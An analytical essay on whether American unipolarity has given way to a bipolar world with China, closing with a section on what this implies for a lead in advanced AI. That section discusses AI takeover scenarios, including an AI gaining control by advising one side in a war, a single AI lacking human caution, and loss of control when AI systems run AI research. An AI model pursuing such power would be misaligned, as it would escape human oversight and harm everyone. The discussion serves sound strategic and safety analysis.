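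China sells the United States more than four times as much as it buys from it, so it has far fewer imports to tax. It therefore restricted exports that American companies could not easily get elsewhere, including rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets and other products. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). A mine at Mountain Pass in California was once the main source, but mining there stopped in 2002 after a toxic spill and years of cheap Chinese competition.

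In April 2025, as America and China sharply raised tariffs on each other, China began requiring exporters to get a licence for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets in electric cars and missiles work at high temperatures. In May its exports of rare-earth magnets were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it had run short of them. Both governments cut their tariffs that month. The shortage probably contributed to the American decision, though Trump was also worried about financial markets and empty shops.

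In October 2025 China added five more rare earths to its export controls and claimed the right to control products made abroad with Chinese material, as the United States had long done with chips. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. After he met Xi in South Korea at the end of the month, China suspended the October rules for a year but kept its April licensing requirements. The United States halved one of its tariffs and suspended a new export control of its own. It had once decided which technologies China could buy, but it was now giving up some of its controls to keep its own factories supplied.

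The US Supreme Court also limited Trump's tariffs in February 2026, when it struck down those he had imposed under an emergency-powers law. He replaced them with a temporary 10 percent tariff and then, in July, with a 12.5 percent tariff on Chinese goods over forced labour. On 25 November his administration proposed further tariffs on 30 trading partners over excess industrial capacity, according to McClelland and Wong's *TPC Tariff Tracker*.

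Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and their governments set up a joint Board of Trade to choose tariffs to remove. After the September meeting in Washington, they proposed tariff cuts covering $60 billion of goods, but they had not settled the details when China extended the truce in November (AsiaOne, *China extends US trade truce by 2 months*, 2026). China also extended its suspension of the October rare-earth rules to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It has suspended until 27 January a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). But it still forbids sales of such materials to American military users (Global Times, *China extends suspension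 of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

China's hold on rare earths will probably weaken if it keeps using them as leverage. In 2010 it cut off shipments to Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat, and Japan then invested in an Australian supplier and reduced its dependence on China from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the following decade. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a large stake in the company that had reopened the Mountain Pass mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. New refineries and magnet factories take years to build, so for now China can seriously damage American manufacturing.

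## Whether the world is now multipolar, bipolar or still unipolar

China can now threaten American aircraft carriers near its coast and cut off magnets that American car factories need, but scholars disagree about whether that makes it a second pole. They mostly agree that the United States ranks first, China second and everyone else far behind, but they differ over which measures of power to use and how close to the leader a state must come to count as a great power.

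### Lind's yardstick

People often argue about great powers without saying how strong a country must be to count as one. In *Back to Bipolarity*, Lind tried to work this out from history. She started with a list of great powers between 1820 and 1990 that historians and political scientists broadly agree on. For each decade, she compared every country on the list with the leading state, which was Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States afterwards. She called the middle half of the results the "normal range" and set the threshold for a great power at the bottom of that range.

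Lind also checked whether each measure could separate the great powers from other countries. GDP, military spending and troop numbers all did this well. GDP per head did not, because many small countries are rich, and Japan was a great power before the Second World War although its people were fairly poor.

| Share of the leading state's level | Normal range | Median | Soviet Union, 1970 | China, 2023 |
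|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at PPP | 17–45% | 27% | 44% | 130% |
| GDP × GDP per head | 8–28% | 15% | 16% | 36% |
| Military spending | 23–105% | 48% | 100% | 32% |

China also has about one and a half times as many troops as the United States, so it passes every threshold. Lind therefore thinks people who argue about when China will overtake America are asking the wrong question. Great powers have often competed fiercely with a leader whose economy was three or four times the size of their own. The Soviet Union matched American military spending, but that took 12 to 14 percent of its output. China spends about 2 percent, so it could afford much more.

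Only the United States and China pass all of Lind's tests. India has a large enough economy and army, but it reaches only 6 percent on the measure that multiplies GDP by GDP per head, and it spends too little on defence. Germany and Japan are rich enough but also spend too little. Russia narrowly passes the combined economic measure but falls short on military spending and troops. Lind concludes that the world is bipolar.

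The thresholds alone cannot establish that. Lind's list has six great powers for 1950 to 1990, including Britain, France and Germany, yet almost everyone calls the Cold War bipolar. She acknowledges that scholars agree less about those years. To identify the poles among the great powers, she also requires a superpower to be far ahead of the next state in rank, a test that goes back to the political scientist Hans Morgenthau. China passes this test too. Its economy is about four times the size of Germany's, the third largest at market exchange rates, and it spends nearly twice as much on its military as Russia.

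### Two readings of 36 percent

The combined economic measure comes from the political scientist Michael Beckley, who uses it to argue that China is much weaker than it looks. *The power of nations* (Beckley 2018) objects that standard measures exaggerate the strength of poor, populous countries. They count everything a country produces but leave out what it must spend on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. Beckley points out that China lost the nineteenth-century Opium Wars to a British force of 7,000, even though it had an army of 800,000 and more than twice Britain's GDP.

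Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per head to estimate roughly what resources a country has left after its costs. He found that measures of this kind predicted the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over the past 200 years better than the standard ones.

Beckley's composite multiplies GDP by GDP per head, so it depends on the square of GDP. If *g* is a country's GDP relative to America's and *p* is its relative population, its score is *g*² ÷ *p*. The Soviet Union in 1970 had a *g* of 0.44 and a *p* of about 1.2, which gives 16 percent. China in 2023 had a *g* of 1.30 and a *p* of about 4.2, which gives 40 percent. Lind's figure of 36 percent corresponds to a *g* of 1.23, so a small difference between GDP estimates changes the score noticeably.

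The choice of exchange rate matters much more. At market rates, China's GDP was 63 percent of America's in 2025, and its score would be only about 10 percent. But Lind calculated her thresholds from PPP data, so the PPP score is the right one to compare with them.

Beckley concludes from the composite that China "lags far behind the United States". Lind accepts that China trails, but compares its 36 percent with the median of 15 percent for past great powers. Both readings are reasonable. Beckley tested his measure on who wins conflicts, and a country with a third of its opponent's net resources would probably be in trouble in a long war. Lind's comparison is better for counting poles, because it addresses who can sustain a serious rivalry, which the Soviet Union did for four decades with 16 percent or less.

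The Chinese figures may also be too high. The economist Luis Martinez used satellite images of night-time lights to estimate that China's growth had been about a third lower than its government reported. If growth was overstated by that much for twenty years, the economy could be roughly 40 percent smaller than the official figures show. China's GDP would then be 78 percent of America's and its composite score about 13 percent, which is slightly below the median but still above the threshold.

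Other indexes are much less favorable to the United States. The Composite Index of National Capability, which many scholars use, combines six measures of population, industry and military strength. It put China close to the United States as early as the 1980s, though hardly anyone believes China was that powerful then. In *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (2022), Moyer, Meisel and Matthews built a newer index and ran 29 scenarios. China overtook the United States before 2060 in 26 of them, most often in the early 2040s.

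### The case for "partial unipolarity"

Brooks and Wohlforth argued in *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023) that the world was neither bipolar nor multipolar and would not soon become either. They call today's system "partial unipolarity", in contrast to the "total unipolarity" of the 1990s. In their view, GDP and military budgets are crude measures from the mid-twentieth century that don't capture how much now depends on advanced technology.

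By one count, 13 kinds of equipment give the United States command of the commons, from nuclear submarines to heavy transport planes. China had less than a fifth as much as the United States in eight of them, and more than a third as much in only two, military satellites and large surface warships. Among the world's 2,000 largest companies, American ones earned 53 percent of the profits in high-tech industries and Chinese ones 6 percent. The United States also received about $125 billion a year for the use of its patents and other intellectual property, more than ten times as much as China.

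Brooks and Wohlforth also argue that China has much less to gain from conquest than earlier challengers did. In 1940 Germany overran France, whose economy was about half the size of Germany's. During the Cold War, Soviet troops were stationed next to West Germany, whose economy in 1970 was two-thirds the size of the Soviet Union's. Taiwan's economy is less than 5 percent of the size of China's, and an invader would probably wreck the chip industry that makes it valuable. Their argument is a good reason to expect the balance of power to change slowly, but it does not show that China is too weak to be a pole.

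Counting submarines and transport planes has a similar problem, because the United States also commanded the commons during the Cold War. As Lind points out, the Soviet Union could not have contested an air battle over the Mediterranean or a fleet battle in the Atlantic. If China's lack of global reach disqualifies it as a pole, the Soviet Union should not count either. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that the Soviet army was a match for the American one in Europe. But that makes strength in one important region the test, and China is now very strong in East Asia.

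Profits are also a poor guide to what a country could do in a conflict. Rare-earth magnets earn far less than software, but American factories cannot do without them.

Joshua Shifrinson, in a reply also published by the Cato Institute, argued that a great power does not need the best technology, only plenty of equipment that is "good enough". Russia and Austria-Hungary were backward by the standards of 1914 but still helped decide whether Europe went to war. He also cited statements by officials and experts that the United States could no longer meet its commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time, and Washington's hard work to enlist India and Japan against China. He thought a state without a serious rival would not need to do this.

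American behaviour is inconsistent, however. In 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called unipolarity "an anomaly" that was bound to end. But Gvalia and Lebanidze (2026) argue in *The Unipolar Delusion* that Washington still acts as though nobody could challenge its dominance. Governments can misjudge their own strength, so their conduct is weaker evidence of polarity than their resources are.

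*Brooks and Wohlforth Reply* (2023), an answer to critics, made the fairly modest claim that the system was "closer to unipolarity" than to the alternatives if polarity means the distribution of resources. In 2016, Brooks and Wohlforth had complained that polarity was too blunt a concept for tracking change, because it forces analysts to put the world in one category or another. They placed China in a class of its own, above Germany, Japan and Russia but far below the United States.

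Even under partial unipolarity, the United States is further from being a singleton than it was in the 1990s. Brooks and Wohlforth accept that China has made the seas near its coast very dangerous for American forces, and that the United States now depends more on its allies to make sanctions work.

### The case for more than two poles

In the Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023), Emma Ashford and Evan Cooper argued that the world was entering "unbalanced multipolarity", in which the United States and China are the strongest powers but second-rank powers such as Japan, India, Germany, France, Britain and Turkey are also important. They distrust any single measure of power, so they looked at several together, including national wealth, population and the Lowy Institute's index of power in Asia.

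Their best evidence is a comparison with the Cold War. In 1950 the United States, its main allies and the communist countries together produced 88 percent of the world's output, according to figures they quote from the analyst Mark Leonard. The same groups now produce 57 percent. Countries outside the two camps accounted for about 1 percent of military spending in the 1960s and now account for 15 percent.

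Lind (2025), in *The Multipolar Mirage*, agrees that middle powers have grown. By her count, their share of world output doubled from about 15 percent in 1990 to 30 percent in 2022, and their share of military spending rose from 7 to 15 percent. But she thinks this growth does not affect polarity, because none of them reaches the threshold. Twenty countries with 1.5 percent of world output each would together equal one country with 30 percent, but they could not compete with the United States in the same way.

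Ashford and Cooper also describe a numerical test that some scholars use. A system is unipolar if one state holds half of all power resources, bipolar if two states together hold half, and multipolar if it takes three or more to reach half. The United States and China accounted for 45 percent of world military spending in 2025, and adding Russia brings the total to 51 percent, according to SIPRI (2026). Judged on military spending alone, the world would be narrowly multipolar. But the United States accounted for 46 percent in 2006, so by the same measure the world was not unipolar even then.

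Other writers use "multipolar" as a forecast. Kupchan, in *Between Two Orders*, a 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, expects the Western democracies' share of world output to fall below 40 percent by 2060, from almost 70 percent just after the Cold War. He thinks China, India and Indonesia will probably be three of the four largest economies later in the century. That would be a good reason to expect multipolarity eventually, but it is little evidence of whether the world is multipolar in 2026.

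Some of the disagreement is only about names. The Ideas Letter's *Power without Ideology* predicts a "multipolar world order" with two superpowers and three lesser great powers, which Lind would probably call bipolar. Thomas Graham's *America's grand strategy for a multipolar world* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026) describes China as a peer competitor "across all dimensions of power" but names no other country as America's equal. In *A bipolar world is taking shape*, written during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, Tan (2026) thought China's rise had brought a two-power system closer.

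### Russia near the threshold

Military spending has changed a good deal since Lind made her calculations. In 2025 the United States spent $954 billion, China about $336 billion and Russia about $190 billion, according to SIPRI. The table's other 2025 figures come from the country shares in SIPRI's *World Military Expenditure 2025* (2026).

| Military spending as a share of America's | 2023 | 2025 |
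|---|---|---|
| China | 32% | 35% |
| Russia | 12% | 20% |
| Germany | 7% | 12% |
| India | 9% | 10% |
| Japan | 5% | 7% |

These shares rose partly because American spending fell by 7.5 percent in 2025, when Washington approved no new military aid for Ukraine. Nan Tian of SIPRI, quoted in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, expects the fall to be brief because Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026.

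Russia's military spending is now close to Lind's threshold of 23 percent, falling about $29 billion short in 2025. Russian soldiers and shells cost less than American ones, and raising the spending figure by 16 percent to adjust for prices would close the gap. In September 2024 Vladimir Putin ordered an increase to 1.5 million active troops, which would take Russia past the threshold for personnel as well.

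A quarter of the results for acknowledged great powers fall below the threshold Lind set, so a country slightly under it could still be a great power. *Mid-Decade Great Power Geostrategic Dynamics* (Lynch, Mankoff and Saunders, 2025), a chapter for the US National Defense University, counts three great powers, with Russia as the third.

Lind answers that a great power would have defeated Ukraine. This is a poor test, because her own list of great powers includes Italy in 1940, the year the Greek army repelled an Italian invasion. Russia's small economy is a better reason to doubt that it is a great power. Its GDP is less than a tenth of America's at market exchange rates, and Russia already spends 7.5 percent of GDP on its military, so it has much less room than China to expand its forces.

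Unipolarity is over because China can sustain a serious rivalry with the United States. The world is now best described as bipolar, with Russia as a doubtful third pole. Multipolarity will become more plausible if India keeps growing. China's composite score rose from only 2 percent in 1990, well below India's today, to past the 8 percent threshold twelve years later.

### A quick change of opinion

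China passed that threshold in 2002. That same year, Brooks and Wohlforth wrote that if American primacy did not constitute unipolarity, "then nothing ever will." Few people would have disagreed, since China was still far behind in military spending. In 2016 Brooks and Wohlforth wrote that almost no one thought the system was bipolar. In December 2025 Ashford said on a Foreign Affairs podcast (2025) that very few people still believed in unipolarity, and that the real dispute was over what had replaced it.

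The usual ratios changed much less between 2016 and 2025. In both years China's economy was about 60 percent of the size of America's at market exchange rates, and its military budget was about a third as large. But a budget measures only one year's spending, and China kept adding ships, missiles and silos over those years.

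## Which explanations of the erosion fit the cases

An explanation of the erosion has to account first for China's growth, which turned a unipolar world into a roughly bipolar one. None of America's other troubles since 1991 had a comparable effect. The Taliban's return, North Korea's bomb and Russia's seizure of Crimea showed limits to American power that had existed from the start.

### Why the United States did not get its way

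Sometimes the United States would have failed even with its greatest possible effort. More often it could have acted but was unwilling to make the necessary sacrifices. In several cases its own actions also strengthened the challenger.

| Case | Could not act | Would not pay the price | Strengthened the challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing new rivals | No | Yes, in China's case | Yes, China |
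| Russian and Chinese nuclear forces | Not safely | Yes, even a small retaliation was too much | No |
| New nuclear states | Missed India's preparations | Yes, over Pakistan and North Korea | Yes, Pakistan |
| Afghanistan and Iraq | Probably, in Afghanistan | Yes, it sent too few troops | Yes, Iran |
| The 2008 crisis | No | No | No |
| Russia's wars | No | Yes, because of the nuclear risk | No |
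| China's growth | Not without its allies | Yes | Yes |

The most common reason was that the United States refused to accept the consequences of acting, and this was mostly good judgement. Bill Clinton had little to gain from destroying one North Korean reactor if it meant hundreds of thousands of South Korean casualties. The financial crisis differs from the other cases because the United States had largely caused the problem, had the means to stop the panic and used them.

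American aid helped Pakistan while it was building a nuclear bomb, and the invasion of Iraq removed Iran's main enemy. Both countries became harder to coerce, but neither came close to being a great power. American policy helped to create a rival only in China's case.

If China's economy had grown only as fast as America's after 1990, it would still be about 6 percent of the size of the American economy. The Taliban would probably still govern Afghanistan and Russia would still hold Crimea. But the next largest military budget would be Russia's, at a fifth of America's, and the world would be almost as unipolar as it was in 1999.

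### Balancing against the strong

Many scholars expected other states to end American predominance deliberately. Kenneth Waltz and Christopher Layne both predicted in 1993 that new great powers would soon rise to offset the United States. Waltz argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that states, with no government above them, look after their own security by building up their own forces and, where there are several great powers, forming alliances.

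For a long time almost no country tried to counter American power. Brooks and Wohlforth pointed out that after 1995 most major powers cut military spending as a share of GDP, and usually in absolute terms. China was the exception. SIPRI estimated at the time that China's spending, adjusted for inflation, rose from $14 billion in 1995 to $23 billion in 2000, which was still only about 2 percent of its output.

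In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne admitted that he and Waltz had been wrong, and gave three reasons:

- They had overlooked how much other large powers stood to gain from siding with the United States.
- Russia, China, Germany and Japan all had problems at home that kept them from competing.
- It is harder to balance against a state that is already dominant than against one that is still rising.

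All three are plausible, but they leave the theory vague about timing. Layne accepted that it can predict a balance will form eventually, but not when. Even Napoleon defeated five coalitions before the sixth brought him down. A theory that allows any length of delay is hard to prove wrong and does little to explain why the American lead shrank when it did.

Balancing explains fairly well how China spent its money. After Clinton sent aircraft carriers towards Taiwan in 1996, China bought submarines and built missiles that could threaten carriers. But China already had reasons to fear American power in 1991, when it was too poor to do much about it, and its desire to balance did not cause the economic growth that later paid for these weapons.

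### Wohlforth's case that unipolarity would last

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, challenged the common view that unipolarity was unstable and prone to conflict. His argument that it would last went roughly like this:

1. The American lead was so large that trying to match it would cost any other state, or group of states, far too much.
2. The United States lies across an ocean from the other large powers, so its strength frightens them less than a strong neighbour's would.
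3. Those powers live close together. If one armed itself to compete with the Americans, its neighbours would take fright and resist it first.

The first step failed. Wohlforth wrote, in a passage Monteiro quotes, that for "many decades" no state was likely to rival the United States in any of the underlying elements of power. Fourteen years later, China's economy was larger than America's at purchasing power parity.

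In 2002 Brooks and Wohlforth also argued that China would remain far behind in technology even if its GDP caught up. Half of its workers were still on farms, and in the 1990s the United States had spent more than 20 times as much on technological development as China had. That gap closed much faster than they expected, and China now spends nearly as much on research and development as the United States after adjusting for prices.

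They also observed, correctly, that the United States was both big and rich, while every possible challenger was only one or the other, and that China and India would need at least a generation to become rich. China's output per person is still only about 15 percent of America's at market exchange rates. But China did not have to become rich to match the size of the American economy. Because it has 4.2 times as many people, it needs just 24 percent of American output per person, and at purchasing power parity it has passed that level.

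The second step held, but Wohlforth's argument left out the fact that the oceans that made the United States less frightening also made it harder for American forces to fight near Taiwan or in Ukraine.

The third step also held, but it had less effect than he had hoped. Japan, India and Australia have all moved closer to the United States as China has grown stronger. But they started late, and in 2025 India and Japan together spent only about half as much on their armed forces as China did. Their resistance has made it harder for China to dominate Asia, but has not stopped it from becoming a great power.

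China also did not need a coalition, because a country with its resources can do most of its balancing alone. Much of the debate in the 1990s was about whether several governments could organise against Washington, and Wohlforth was right that this would be very difficult. Russia and China still have no alliance that commits either to fight for the other. In 2023 Brooks and Wohlforth treated the continued lack of balancing as evidence that the world was still unipolar, but this gives too little weight to what China can do alone.

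Wohlforth was less accurate about what would happen when Washington took sides in a quarrel. In another passage that Monteiro quotes, he wrote that there could then be "little doubt about which party will prevail". The United States sided with Ukraine in 2022 and the outcome is still in doubt, although Washington did not send its own army. Wohlforth had also said that his argument applied less well when a second-tier power threatened a weak state without close American ties. But that exception does not cover Georgia, a close American partner that lost to Russia in five days in 2008.

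### Soft balancing

Governments that could not match American forces could still obstruct their use. The political scientist Robert Pape argued in *Soft Balancing against the United States* (2005) that some had begun to do so over Iraq. France, Germany and Russia tried to keep the Security Council from approving the 2003 invasion, and Turkey refused to let American troops cross its territory. Pape thought such obstruction made American power harder to use and could lead to ordinary military balancing later.

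Brooks and Wohlforth objected in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, in the same issue, that governments obstruct one another all the time for ordinary reasons. They may disagree about a policy, want to protect trade, worry about their own region or need votes. Brooks and Wohlforth argued that calling a government's behaviour balancing explains nothing unless the government acts in order to check American power.

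The events of 2003 mostly support the view that allies refused to back the Iraq war because of domestic politics, not to balance American power. Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, had just won a close election in which he campaigned against the war. In the Turkish parliament, more members voted for the American request to send troops through Turkey than against it, but abstentions left it short of a majority, and most Turks opposed the war. Neither country then tried to build forces to rival America's.

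Other governments paid most of the cost of the Gulf War in 1991, but the United States paid nearly all the cost of the Iraq War that began in 2003. Losing their support was therefore expensive, whatever their motives for withholding it. But it did not prevent the invasion, and it hardly changed how strong the United States was compared with China.

Layne described another possibility, "economic prebalancing", in which a state closes the economic and technological gap first and avoids an early arms race. In 2006 he thought China was doing this, and its later military build-up fits this account. But almost every poor country wants to grow, whatever it thinks of the United States, and China began its economic reforms in the late 1970s, when it regarded Washington as a partner against Moscow.

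### Uneven growth and the spread of technology

The political scientist Robert Gilpin started from a simpler point, that countries grow at different rates. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), he argued that a leading state sets up an international order that suits it and at first gains a great deal from it. Its technology and methods then spread to other states, which can copy them without paying the full cost of inventing them. Meanwhile the leading state's own costs rise, because it has to defend the order and its people want to consume more. Power shifts towards faster-growing states until the order no longer reflects who is strong, and in the past a major war has usually resolved that mismatch.

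This account fits China's rise better than the other accounts do, especially the part about technology spreading. American trade, investment and universities helped China catch up, and so did sea lanes that the US Navy protected. The account also fits India's and Pakistan's bombs, since nuclear weapons were more than fifty years old by 1998.

Gilpin's point about the leader's rising costs fits less well, because the United States' share of the world economy hardly declined. Krauthammer noted in 1990 that this share had been between 22 and 26 percent for most of the twentieth century, apart from the years just after the Second World War. It was still 26 percent in 2025, so China became a rival while the American economy was doing well.

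Catch-up growth also does not happen in every poor country, as Mexico's slow growth shows. Gilpin's argument can explain why a leading state's advantages tend to spread, but someone in 1991 would have needed to know a lot about Chinese policy to predict that China would use them so well. China's success mattered so much only because the country had more than a billion people. If South Korea had grown as fast, it would have become very rich without changing the number of great powers.

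The major war has not come, probably in part because of nuclear weapons.

### Overextension

The historian Paul Kennedy made the best-known case that great powers exhaust themselves. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), he argued that they take on more and more commitments and spend so much defending them that they leave too little for productive investment. Their economies then fall behind, which makes the commitments even harder to afford. He warned that the United States risked "imperial overstretch" because it had more interests and obligations than it could defend at once.

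The United States pulled ahead of rich allies that spent much less on defence, which is the opposite of what should have happened if military spending had held its economy back. Japan kept its defence spending at about 1 percent of GDP for decades, yet its economy went from half the size of America's in 2002 to about a seventh by 2025. A weak yen exaggerates the difference but does not reverse it. Kennedy himself wrote after the September 11 attacks that being the single superpower "on the cheap is astonishing", as Brooks and Wohlforth recall.

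In 1990 Krauthammer saw low taxes and domestic spending as a greater danger to American power than commitments abroad, and that view still looks sound. Since 2024 the federal government has spent more on interest than on defence. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq added to the federal debt, but tax cuts, pensions, health care and the economic rescues of 2008 and 2020 together added much more.

Kennedy's narrower claim, that the United States could not defend all its interests at once, has held up better. During the Iraq war, commanders in Afghanistan were short of troops and drones. According to Defense Priorities (2024), a Washington think tank that favours a smaller military role abroad, "restrainers" think the country is already very secure and has taken on too many commitments, and they want allies to do more. Much of today's shortage of forces comes from China's rise. In 1993 the Pentagon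 planned for two wars against countries like Iraq and North Korea, and a force of that size is much less adequate when one of the enemies might be China.

### Wars with weaker states

Monteiro agrees with Wohlforth that great powers cannot fight one another in a unipolar world, because it has only one great power. But he argues that the lone superpower is likely to fight weaker states. During the Cold War, a small country that defied Washington could look to Moscow for protection, whereas after 1991 it had to protect itself.

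In Monteiro's view, this can lead to war even if the superpower only wants to keep things as they are. A small state cannot be sure of that, so it may try to arm itself, and the superpower may attack to prevent it. Or the small state may attempt a limited change, such as taking a piece of territory, without knowing how strongly the superpower will object.

He supports the argument with a count of how often great powers were at war:

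| Period | Great powers' years at war |
|---|---|
| Several great powers, 1816–1945 | 18% |
| Two great powers, 1946–1989 | 16% |
| One great power, 1990–2011 | 59% |

The last figure comes from a single country, which was at war in 13 of 22 years. The Cold War figure is also lower than it would be for the United States alone, because it includes the Soviet Union. American forces fought in Korea and Vietnam for 13 of those 44 years, or 30 percent.

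Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, replied to Monteiro that the years since 1990 had been the most peaceful on record by almost any other measure, including an individual's risk of dying in organised violence. He thought Monteiro's statistics essentially reflected the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The two counterinsurgency campaigns accounted for well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990, and he regarded the interventions as "permitted but not dictated by unipolarity".

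Counting each of the four wars only in the year it began (1991, 1999, 2001 and 2003) supports him. The United States would then have been at war in 4 of the 22 years, or 18 percent, the same as for the great powers before 1945. The lack of a rival made it easier to invade Iraq, but it did not force George W. Bush to invade or to stay for years.

Monteiro's argument fits nuclear proliferation better. He classes North Korea as a "major power" alongside China, despite the vast difference between them, because it can deter an American attack. Iran still lacked that ability when the United States and Israel attacked it in 2026. No great power fought on Iran's behalf, so even though the world is no longer unipolar, a small state in a dispute with the United States cannot count on another great power to defend it.

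### Support at home

Monteiro also thought the growing cost of such wars might turn the superpower's public against them and lead the country to disengage. Krauthammer had raised a similar doubt in 1990. He was sure America could support its position, but much less sure Americans would be willing to do so.

Domestic support for American leadership was thin well before the Iraq war. In April 1999, a month into NATO's air campaign over Kosovo and before any American had died in combat there, the House of Representatives split 213 to 213 on a resolution endorsing it. Clinton had already ruled out sending ground troops. Iraq and Afghanistan made voters warier still, and factory closures caused by Chinese competition gave many of them another reason to doubt that American leadership benefited them.

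This helps explain why Barack Obama did not bomb Syria in 2013 and why Joe Biden left Afghanistan in 2021. It cannot explain China's rise, most of which came earlier. Congress also kept funding the world's most expensive armed forces, and in 2026 Donald Trump began a large war against Iran months after his administration had denounced the pursuit of global domination. In 1999 Wohlforth saw American failure to stay involved in the world as the main threat to unipolarity, but it ended even though the United States stayed involved.

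### How the forecasts turned out

Several of these writers put dates on their predictions, or nearly did. The last forecast in the table comes from China's intelligence agency, as Brooks and Wohlforth reported it in 2002.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Krauthammer, 1990 | Unipolarity would last three or four decades, or one if Americans ruined their economy | Close, though only one rival has appeared |
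| Layne, 1993 | New great powers would emerge between 2000 and 2010 | Mostly wrong |
| Wohlforth, 1999 | No state would rival America in any element of power for many decades | Wrong on total output within 14 years |
| Chinese intelligence, by 2002 | China would have slightly over a third to slightly over half of American capabilities in 2020 | About right on military strength, too low on GDP |

Krauthammer made the best forecast among the Americans. Unipolarity has no exact end date, but most experts stopped believing in it between about 2016 and 2025, or 25 to 34 years after the Soviet collapse. He had warned that it might last only a decade if the economy was ruined, which did not happen. He wrongly expected several equal powers to emerge, as in the world before 1914. In 2002 he also made his forecast worse by deciding that it had been too cautious.

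Layne could claim a little credit, because China's economy reached the usual size for a great power around 2002. But he had expected several new great powers, including Germany and Japan, and he conceded that he had been wrong.

The Chinese estimate is harder to judge because it concerned "comprehensive national power", an index of many kinds of strength. In 2020 China's military spending was about a third of America's, near the bottom of the estimated range. Its GDP was about 70 percent of America's at market exchange rates, well above the top. On Beckley's combined measure, China was at 36 percent of the American level in 2023. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, Chinese strategists had become noticeably less optimistic since the mid-1990s about closing the gap soon. The strategists were right to expect that China would still be behind in 2020, but they underestimated how fast its economy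 would grow.

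## What the episode implies for a temporary lead in advanced AI

America's lead after 1991 suggests a comforting argument about artificial intelligence. The United States was far ahead in weapons, technology and wealth, yet it never controlled the world, and within about 30 years China had become a serious rival. If leads fade, a country or company that gets ahead in AI will probably not rule forever either.

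The argument depends on three doubtful assumptions: that the American lead was a fair test, that a leader in AI would be as restrained as the United States was, and that others would have time to catch up.

### What counts as a decisive lead

Bostrom calls a lead that could end in permanent control a "decisive strategic advantage". *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading guide to his book of the same year, defines this as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". A project would have to gain this advantage and then choose to use it to form a singleton.

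The United States never faced that choice. Russia could have destroyed it at any time after 1991, and during the nuclear monopoly of the 1940s the United States had too few bombs to be sure of beating the Soviet army. The American case therefore shows what can happen to a very large lead that is not decisive, but it is weak evidence about a leader that could safely disarm everyone else.

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru may be a closer precedent, since a few hundred men with better weapons brought down two empires. Readers of Grace's guide objected that smallpox and many local allies had also helped the Spaniards. Another reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that an AI could use local allies too, for example by advising one side in a human war and ending up in charge.

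In the same guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate, because the group earns more by selling its invention than by hoarding it, and because the rest of the world does more research than it can. He calculated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Even that would bring it to only $10 trillion, less than a tenth of world output. But the largest AI companies now spend far more than a billion dollars a year, and a company with a budget of $100 billion would need only a hundredfold jump to reach the same total.

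### Why a leader might hold back

Bostrom gives several reasons why people with a decisive advantage might not use it. Governments usually value what they have more than what they might gain, so few would risk all their territory for a one-in-ten chance of expanding it tenfold. Some leaders follow moral rules even when breaking them would benefit them. Leaders also cannot be sure that an attempt to seize power would work as planned.

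People who seize power together also have to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 can shut out the other 40, then 35 of the 60 might later shut out the remaining 25, so each member has some reason to defend the existing rules. Bostrom thinks a single AI with one set of goals would not have this problem and might also lack human caution and scruples.

His contrast may be too sharp for today's AI systems, which learn from human writing and which companies train to accept human oversight. Copies of one system might also end up working for different owners with different aims. But training AI systems to accept oversight is unreliable. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, expect that people would lose control if they let AI systems run AI research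 at full speed, even with the best existing safeguards.

American restraint is only partly reassuring, because much of it came from the harm that using force would have done. If AI had let Bill Clinton disable North Korea's reactor and artillery in 1994 without killing anyone, he might well have done it. Bostrom similarly argues that conquering the world by nuclear war in the 1940s would have been monstrous, but that a government able to disarm every other country at the press of a button would be much more tempted to take over.

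The leader might also be a company, which has no army and depends on a government that can tax it, regulate it or take it over. Bostrom expects governments to nationalise any project they think is close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to start stealing the world's resources. In either case, officials would have to notice the company's progress in time, and AI companies know much more about their unreleased models than outsiders do.

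### How a six-month lead could become a large one

China needed decades to catch up with a US economy that grew about 3 percent a year. In AI, a lead of a few months could matter much more, depending on how fast the technology improves.

Suppose two AI projects follow exactly the same path six months apart, and that a single number can measure their capability. If capability doubles n times in six months, the leader is 2^n times as capable as the follower.

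| Time for capability to double | Advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4-fold |
| 7 months | 1.8-fold |
| 3.6 months | 3.2-fold |
| 1 month | 64-fold |

The two middle rows use measured growth rates, but of something narrower than power. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete with a 50% success rate. That length used to double about every seven months. By early 2026 it was growing about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, which forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. A system that can do tasks three times as long is not necessarily three times as useful in a war.

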